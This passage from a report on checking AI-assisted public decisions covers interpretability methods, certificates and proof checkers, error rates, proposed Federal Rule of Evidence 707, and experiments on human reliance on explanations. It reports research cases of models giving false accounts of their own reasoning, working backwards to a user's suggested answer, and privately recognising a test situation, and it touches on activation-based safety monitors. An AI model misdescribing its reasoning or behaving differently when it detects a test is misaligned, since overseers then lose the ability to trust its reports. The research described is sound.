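The argument for requiring a justification based on internal mechanisms is that the alternatives are weaker. The model itself writes its chain of thought and its citations, so anyone who uses them to explain its output is relying on the model's own account. A log is more trustworthy, but it records only the network's inputs and outputs, not how the network combined the savings, the exception and the date to produce the word "refuse". Someone who suspects that a particular component was responsible can test this by changing only that component and seeing whether the output changes. The result doesn't depend on how accurately the model describes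 itself.

### Activation patching

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads carry information from one token to another, for example from a payment date to the word "compensation" later in the file. The MLPs then process the numbers at each token separately. Even a fairly small model, such as the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, has 1,024 attention heads.

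Activation patching tests these components with two prompts that differ in one respect:

1. Run the model on one prompt (the "clean" run) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt (the "corrupted" run) and record the output.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one component's activations with the ones saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards that of the clean run.

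Researchers usually measure the output as the gap between the model's raw scores for two possible next tokens. The patching score is then

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the assistant applies the injury-compensation exception correctly to a test claim, refusing when the payment is 14 months old and approving when it is 8 months old. The score for "refuse" minus the score for "approve" is 4 in the 14-month run (clean) and −2 in the 8-month run (corrupted). When a specialist copies one head's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, the corrupted run's result rises from −2 to 2.5. The patching score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. Copying this head alone restores three quarters of the difference between the two runs, so the head probably carries much of the information about the date.

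Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the output needs the component. The two directions can give different results. If the output needs two components together, corrupting either one changes the output, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

A high score can also mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a component may score highly because the model needs it to write fluent text of any kind. It recommends comparing the component with others of similar general importance, since almost any important component would beat a random one. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that the altered prompt can push the network into an unusual state and produce a spurious effect. They add that measuring probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components appear to matter most.

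### How one model adds a citation

*How Do LLMs Cite?* used patching to study why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation to an answer. Van Dort and Heuss asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They asked each question once with a short document that gave the answer, and once with a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They measured how strongly the model preferred the opening bracket of a citation over a full stop.

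Patching suggested that the process has three stages:

1. The first layer adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this on to the word "Uganda" in the question.
2. Many components in layers 10 to 20 process that information.
3. Later layers raise the score of the opening bracket.

The best evidence for the first stage comes from swapping activations between two runs in which the question had exactly the same words. Swapping them at just one of those words was enough to restore or remove the citation, so the activations there apparently record that the document mentioned the same country as the question. The mechanism was much easier to break than to trigger. Corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

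Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow heuristic of citing a document that names the thing the question asks about. They had expected the model's internal representation of its answer to be a main influence on the citation, because a faithful citation should depend on how the model reached the answer. That representation wasn't among the strongest influences. Citing may therefore run partly in parallel with answering, which would help explain why other models attached citations to answers they had produced from memory.

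The experiment doesn't fully establish either conclusion. The supporting documents both named the right country and gave the answer, while the distractors generally did neither, so the comparison can't distinguish matching a name from finding the answer. Adding documents that named the country without giving the answer, such as ones about Uganda's wildlife, would have helped to tell the two apart. The researchers also didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't check how many of them also contribute to the citation.

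They did show that the components they found affect citations. When they multiplied the components' outputs by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers barely changed. Multiplying the outputs of a different set of components by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

These repairs are of limited use to a reviewer because they change how often the model cites without making it cite only what it used. On the full set of questions, turning the components up produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and turning them down reduced both.

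The repairs also transferred poorly to the multi-document questions in HotpotQA. On 6,808 of these, the model originally cited exactly the required documents 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 raised this to 2.4%. With a multiplier of 1.3, the model both answered correctly and cited the right documents on 124 questions, up from 4. The share of correct answers also rose from 55% to 64%, which suggests that the components do more than handle citations.

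### Attribution graphs

Patching works best when a researcher already has a component or a pair of prompts in mind. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used a broader method to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to perform several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's MLPs with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly each one influenced the others and the output. The researchers removed the weaker links and manually grouped related features.

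For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a shortcut. The researchers then tested the Texas step in Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

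The model's account of its own computation was less accurate for addition. Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. One set of features gave a rough estimate of the sum, near 92, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The schoolbook account justifies the answer, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is right, but it is a false description of how Haiku computed it.

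A third example is closer to the colleague's note in Ms A's file. The researchers asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards to this figure by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. The graph didn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method doesn't trace what causes attention patterns.

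The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. An official can't select only the claims for which the method works, so at the same success rate about three in four refusals would have no usable account.

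The graphs also describe a replacement for Haiku. The replacement doesn't reproduce Haiku's activations exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" that make up the difference. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a graph is therefore only a hypothesis about Haiku, and they test it by changing the corresponding activations in Haiku itself. This shows whether the graph is right about the steps they test, but it doesn't reveal influences hidden in the error nodes, which could include the factor a reviewer is looking for.

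The method has spread beyond Anthropic. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces such graphs for popular open-weight models. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps, from city to state to capital, in Llama 3.1 8B. It also automates the grouping and labelling that people had done by hand.

### More than one mechanism

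Interventions can support an explanation without ruling out others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A program could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

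The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then interpreted them. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of the algorithm being tested would. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

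Larger models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two common ways of disabling neurons, setting their output to zero and replacing it with a value from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and offers stability guarantees as a remedy.

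Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured what this would mean for an audit. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Finding a circuit involves several choices, including how to disable a component and how to score the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a supplier might put in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

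Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to the late ones. Requiring everyone to use the same scoring method, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Some of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit, but when Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers were responsible. Mahale also produced statements for affected people, which put the relevant part of the input first. The simplest of these had only two possible versions, and 39.5% of pairs gave different versions.

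Mahale proposes letting a supplier file such evidence only if the most common statement accounts for a set share of all defensible analyses. Even a lenient threshold of 80% would be almost double the share in this test. A regulator could instead prescribe every setting. Two auditors would then agree, but their agreement wouldn't show that the circuit they found was the right one.

One reply is that different circuits may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. That reply doesn't apply to Mahale's circuits, because their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. However, the Pythia study changed the inputs, while Mahale mainly changed the settings of the analysis. Mahale's result also comes from one small model and one task. The circuits agreed more often than random ones of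 the same size, so the method finds something real.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the more pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. This suits many of the questions a reviewer asks. An assistant that applies the savings rule correctly could subtract Ms A's compensation from her savings and compare 13,000 euros with the limit of 16,000, or it could add the compensation to the limit and compare 18,000 with 21,000. The two methods always give the same answer, so the official doesn't need to know which one the network uses. The official needs to know whether the compensation and its date affect the recommendation, and an experiment can test that without identifying a unique circuit.

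The pragmatic response is less satisfactory when the competing explanations differ in a way that matters legally. For example, one explanation might attribute a refusal to the claimant's savings and another to an address that tends to go with higher savings. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that observations can't settle which of two incompatible explanations is true if both predict them. The reviewer would need a case in which the two explanations predict different outputs, such as a claim from someone with the same savings and a different address.

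### From a cause to a reason

A court can't do much with the finding that a head in layer 15 raised the score of the word "refuse". It needs a reason it can compare with the savings rule, such as the age of a payment. Researchers can sometimes describe a mechanism in those terms. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph linked the woman's condition to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention, and those features to visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis.

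A doctor can weigh that chain of reasons. But people chose the label "pre-eclampsia" after looking at the texts that activate certain features. The researchers describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications", and an opposing lawyer could reasonably ask whether a different label would fit the same features.

A mechanism that doesn't supply a good reason can still help a court by showing that a stated reason played no part. For example, the public body might defend its decision to refuse Ms A by saying the assistant took the date of her compensation into account. A specialist with the model's weights finds that the score for "refuse" exceeds the score for "approve" by 4 on her file. The gap is still 4 when the specialist changes the payment from 8 months ago to 14 months ago. Under the rules this change should turn an approval into a refusal, so the assistant can't have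 applied the exception.

That test only changes the file, so an official without the weights could run it too, but would miss an effect too small to reverse the recommendation. Patching can then help locate the failure. The usual patching score can't be calculated here because the clean and corrupted runs have the same result, so the formula would divide by zero. Instead, the specialist can take the head that carried the date in the test claim, where the assistant did apply the exception, and copy its activations from the 14-month version of Ms A's file into the 8-month version. If these activations differ but swapping them leaves the gap at 4, the date reached that head but the network didn't use it there. If they are the same in both versions, the date never reached that head.

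This would defeat the public body's defence, though it still wouldn't show that Ms A qualifies.

### Auditing claims about mechanisms

If a public body and a claimant each hired a specialist, the two might disagree. Lan and colleagues describe a real disagreement between two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later showed that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues argue that people who might rely on such findings in medicine or finance currently have no way to certify them. They propose three remedies:

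- A public platform on which researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time.
- Guidelines that experts develop from the practices that turn out to be useful there.
- A record for each claim of the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on.

Their early examples of guidelines suggest questions for a reviewer. Did the specialist test the method on a scrambled or random network, where it should find nothing? Did they report the cases in which the explanation failed? Did they try several kinds of altered prompt? Does the proposed circuit match the model's behaviour less well when each component is removed in turn? If removing a component doesn't worsen the match, the explanation doesn't need that component.

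The proposal has precedents, including the GRADE system for rating the quality of medical evidence. But it only calls for standards, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. A public body commissioning such an audit today would have to choose its own standard. Mahale's threshold is more specific, but in the only case for which anyone has calculated it, the evidence would fail.

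### Translating activations into text

Some researchers now try to convert activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to do this. The first copy describes an activation in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, because a description must contain a lot of information about an activation if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

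This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

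A description of an activation is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because it shows what information is present but not what the model did with it. Such descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation that the model has inferred from context. Even if a description of the activations in Ms A's case mentioned her gender, that wouldn't show that her gender affected the refusal.

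In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into tools of this kind. His team long aimed for a complete account of how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

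Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic's production monitors now build on it. His team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some false descriptions are tolerable in a monitor if people investigate what it flags, but someone who relies on a single description to justify a refusal does so without that check.

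## Checking the output instead of explaining it

A reviewer who can verify that an output is correct may not need an explanation of how the system produced it. Suppose a language model states that 8,633 is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and gives 89 and 97 as proof. Anyone can check this by multiplying them. The proof holds whether the model remembered the factors, searched for them or guessed, and even if its chain of thought describes a different process.

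The two factors are a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm that an answer is right. A good certificate is much easier to check than to find. Someone who divided 8,633 by each prime in turn would reach 89 on the 24th attempt, while checking the two factors takes one multiplication. A bad certificate doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. If the model offered 88 and 97, which multiply to 8,536, the reviewer should reject the certificate, but 8,633 would still be composite.

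### Programs that certify their answers

A conventional program returns an answer that the user has to trust. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that also returns a certificate that the answer is correct. A separate checker takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects them.

Both "yes" and "no" answers can have certificates. *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of colouring a network with two colours so that no two linked points match. An office has the same problem if it wants to split its staff into two teams and keep apart any two people with a conflict of interest. If a split is possible, the certificate is the two team lists, and the checker confirms that they separate every conflicting pair. If it isn't possible, the certificate is a ring of conflicts with an odd number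 of people. For example, Ana has a conflict with Ben, Ben with Carl, and Carl with Ana. If Ana is in the first team, Ben must be in the second and Carl in the first, which puts Carl with Ana.

A refusal is also a "no" answer, and a public body could require a certificate for it. The savings rule has a limited number of exceptions, so the assistant would have to supply, for each one, the fact that rules it out. A compensation payment made 14 months ago, for example, would rule out the injury-compensation exception. Ms A's payment was 8 months old, so the assistant could only leave that entry blank or give 8 months, and a simple program would reject the refusal either way. This check catches an exception that the assistant missed, even when its citation is correct, provided that someone has listed all the exceptions and the date in the file is right.

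Mehlhorn points out that a developer can keep the program secret and publish only the checker, so a supplier that regards its model as a trade secret could still give Ms A a way to test the result.

### Proof checkers

Many claims need a long argument instead of two numbers. Proof checkers such as Lean apply the same idea to them:

1. A person or an AI model writes the claim in Lean's formal language. The claim about 8,633 becomes "there are two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633".
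2. They write a proof, often with commands that search for the next steps. Here the proof supplies 89 and 97.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Reviewers have to trust the kernel, but not the model or the search commands. If the model makes up a step, the kernel rejects the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore considers writing such proofs one of the best applications for language models.

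Proofs in ordinary prose take reviewers much longer to check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and, according to Anthropic, took months to verify. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes a challenge of ten research-level problems and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Translating a long proof into Lean has also been slow. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem. AI models can now write some Lean proofs of research results themselves.

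A proof can pass the kernel without helping anyone understand the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model solved ten problems and then formalised the solutions in Lean. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of the manuscripts dwells on routine setup and buries its main idea, and adds that the Lean proof doesn't help readers understand the result either. OpenAI notes that outside mathematicians checked a different result, a disproof of a conjecture in geometry, and wrote a companion paper to explain the argument. The model wrote the Lean proofs of the ten results after finding its arguments, so they are post hoc justifications that don't record how it found them, but they still prove the results.

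Proof checkers can also establish properties of software. Kleppmann would rather have an AI model prove that its code is correct than have people review the code, and argues that developers could verify much more software if proofs became much cheaper to produce. A proof covers every input within its scope, not just the ones someone tested, but that scope can be narrow. For example, a proof might show that a single-threaded program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but leave open what happens with larger inputs or several threads.

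### What people still have to check

Lean accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, and an author can add axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A reviewer has to look for both. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI's ten main files contain no placeholders, declare no axioms of their own, and rely only on three standard axioms. Software can make these checks very quickly.

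A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what its author meant, because the kernel can't detect a mistranslation. The result of a mistranslation is what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target".

For example, a public body might want proof that its benefits software applies the savings rule correctly. A programmer writes the statement "nobody with countable savings above 16,000 euros receives the grant", and Lean confirms the proof. But a program that refuses everyone would also satisfy that statement, so the programmer adds a second one, that the software refuses people under the savings rule only if their countable savings exceed 16,000 euros. If the formal definition of "countable savings" omits the injury-compensation exception, Lean could still confirm both statements for a program that wrongly refuses Ms A.

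Such mistakes occur in practice. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to verify the mathematics of its own system, VEIL. The work uncovered a bug, but a mistake in the trusted base, which the proofs take for granted, had made one theorem weaker than intended. The company found most of the problems it describes only after building a tool to help people audit the work. The kernel reduces what people have to read, but someone who knows what the law or the conjecture requires still needs to read the rest carefully.

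### Relying on an error rate

A model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, or judges whether two photographs show the same person, can't provide proof of its answer. Under a weaker form of the view, evidence about the system can serve instead. If a system was right in 98% of test cases, people may have good reason to rely on it without understanding it, as doctors did with paracetamol in the example from Babic and colleagues.

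That is reasonable when the reviewer knows nothing else about a case, but an official reading a claim file usually knows much more. Suppose the public body tests its assistant on 10,000 old claims with known correct outcomes. In 300 of them, the claimant had received injury compensation and had total savings above 16,000 euros.

| Claims | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury compensation and total savings above the limit | 300 | 120 | 60% |
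| All others | 9,700 | 80 | 99.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

Of the 300 claimants, 180 should have received the grant because their compensation was exempt, and excluding it brought their savings below the limit. The assistant correctly refused the other 120 but also refused 120 of the 180. Half of its 240 refusals in cases like Ms A's were wrong, even though the body could truthfully tell her that the assistant is 98% accurate.

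Ms A could be placed in an even narrower group, the 180 people whose savings were below the limit once exempt compensation was excluded. Every refusal in that group was wrong. But to find out whether she belongs in it, the official has to apply the savings rule to her figures. If she does belong, that calculation already shows that her refusal was wrong, so the official doesn't need the error rate.

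Errors in a small group are also easy to miss. A test on 1,000 claims would include only about 30 of this kind. If the assistant got all 30 right, its true error rate in the group could still be almost 10%, because an assistant with a 9.5% error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting 30 right in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The results also apply only to the version the body tested, and a supplier may change a model without changing its name.

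Error rates are more useful for deciding how to use a system. Given the figures in the table, the body could reasonably check most recommendations lightly and have an official work out every claim involving injury compensation. It may have to defend that choice in court.

### Proposed Rule 707

American courts have to decide how much validation is enough when a party offers an AI system's output as evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be reliable, and this requirement covers any AI tool the expert used. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, for example when the witness merely operated a facial recognition program and doesn't know how it works. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces an abstract in which the law professor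 Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

To close this gap, the committee that Judge Furman chairs proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, and most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" but decided to study it further instead of publishing it for more comments. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees the work, also declined to recommend action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,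 Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

Under the revised draft, the party offering the output would have to show that it

- will help the judge or jury,
- is based on sufficient facts or data,
- is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
- reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

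The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Commentators had disagreed about whether such evidence always needs an expert or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough. The draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and the party establishes a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

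A headline accuracy figure would not be enough. Under the note, courts should consider whether the training data represents the relevant population well enough and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. They should also consider whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. Rule 707 would govern evidence in federal trials, not benefit decisions, but the 98% figure is inadequate by the same criteria. The relevant tests are those on people with injury compensation, and the assistant failed 40% of the time in those tests.

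Furman also acknowledges that a lawyer can't cross-examine a program. The note therefore suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### Judgments that have no checker

The official can check the recommendation to refuse Ms A without an expert or an error rate. Her countable savings come to 13,000 euros when the official recalculates them, so the savings rule doesn't bar her, whatever led the assistant to recommend refusal. This check works because the rule gives a single answer from a few facts, and the documents establish those facts. The official still has to do the calculation properly, and experiments have to measure how reliably people catch errors.

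Suppose an assistant instead advises that a man who wants to adopt is not a "suitable parent", or that stopping someone's benefit for six months is a "proportionate" response to a false statement. An official can check whether the man has the conviction the advice cites, or whether the statement was false. But no calculation leads from those facts to the conclusion. Two experienced officials could agree on every fact and still disagree about suitability, without either making a mistake that a checker could find.

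Error rates are less informative here too, because someone has to supply the right answers for the test. A developer might use the past decisions of adoption panels. If an assistant agrees with them in 95% of cases, it imitates the panels well, but if the panels rejected single men too readily, it may have learned to do the same. Later outcomes would only partly solve this problem, since nobody can observe how a child would have fared with an applicant the panel rejected.

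A reviewer can still find some defects. Changing the applicant's sex in the file may change the advice, or the advice may rest on a factual error or omit something the law requires officials to consider. Any of these would be a good reason to reject it. But advice that passes these checks may still be a poor judgment, so the reviewer also has to assess the reasons for it. An official who calls six months proportionate has to explain why three would not have been enough, and the reviewer has to judge that explanation.

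## What reviewers catch and what access they need

The official handling Ms A's claim has to notice the missing exception, and whatever the assistant attaches to its recommendation could make that easier or harder. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people have to solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, and solve the maze themselves if it does.

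A reader can verify the answer by checking the path, but most explanations offer nothing similar to check. If a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists age as the main factor, the reader can't tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases, though they accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a system.

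Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and checked whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five results where the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but people shown only the AI's answer and its confidence score also did better than either alone. This suggests that being able to verify the answer helps, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known.

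Two experiments reached different results on whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions with an AI's help. Explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence score, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Highlighting the path made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard, because following the path then took much less effort than solving the maze.

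### Passages, links and explanations

More recent experiments use answers from language models. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife research, such as a study's location. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and another saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

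Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%. But people who saw the explanation accepted far more answers, so they must have missed more errors. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that people reject, then

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*d* − 0.3

The explanation group was right 80.8% of the time and accepted 86.5% of answers, so *d* is about 40%. The table below shows the same calculation for all three groups. The times cover only the answers that people judged correctly.

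| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 40% | 2% | 25.4 |

Irons and colleagues told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer, which may have encouraged trust. They actually prompted the model to justify the answer it was given, whether right or wrong. A public body that asks a model to write the reasons for a refusal gives it much the same instruction.

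Suppose someone checks 200 such answers a week, 20 of them wrong. At these rates, a checker using paragraphs instead of explanations would spend about 25 minutes longer and catch 16 errors instead of 8. The checker would also reject about 29 right answers instead of 3, and someone would have to recheck those. Checking a claim file takes much longer than checking a news article, but the trade-off is similar.

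Links to sources help less, because many people don't open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Seconds per question when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 53 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 63 |
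| Links to sources | 31.8% | 83 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 86 |

The rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot group had got wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people rejected its answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found similarly low use of links with real chatbots. Even ChatGPT's users, who engaged with references the most, clicked them only about 12% of the time.

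### Reasoning that readers can follow

Some explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory and 16.7% when they were consistent. So readers can spot an error from written reasoning if they have all the information they need.

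Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find mistakes in worked solutions to school maths problems. With ordinary written reasoning, participants were right 73.5% of the time and took 64.7 seconds per solution. With an interactive diagram of the same steps, they were right 85.6% of the time and took 57.9 seconds. The researchers had planted an error in nine tenths of the solutions they drew on, so participants had more reason to look for mistakes than an official usually does.

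Logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, also contain all the facts a reader needs. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten such questions each, with an AI that was wrong on four. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5% of the time. People who also saw the AI's explanation did so 47.5% of the time, and they followed its correct answers more often too. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a misprint.

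The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, where people given a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors and people shown its probability for each option corrected 37.5%, though that difference could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 27 people, adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

Reasoning also helps less when it is too advanced for the reader to follow. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge answers to very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. Half the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people.

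| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing raw reasoning didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers, so it didn't help them catch errors. This result also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Arguments on both sides did best, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

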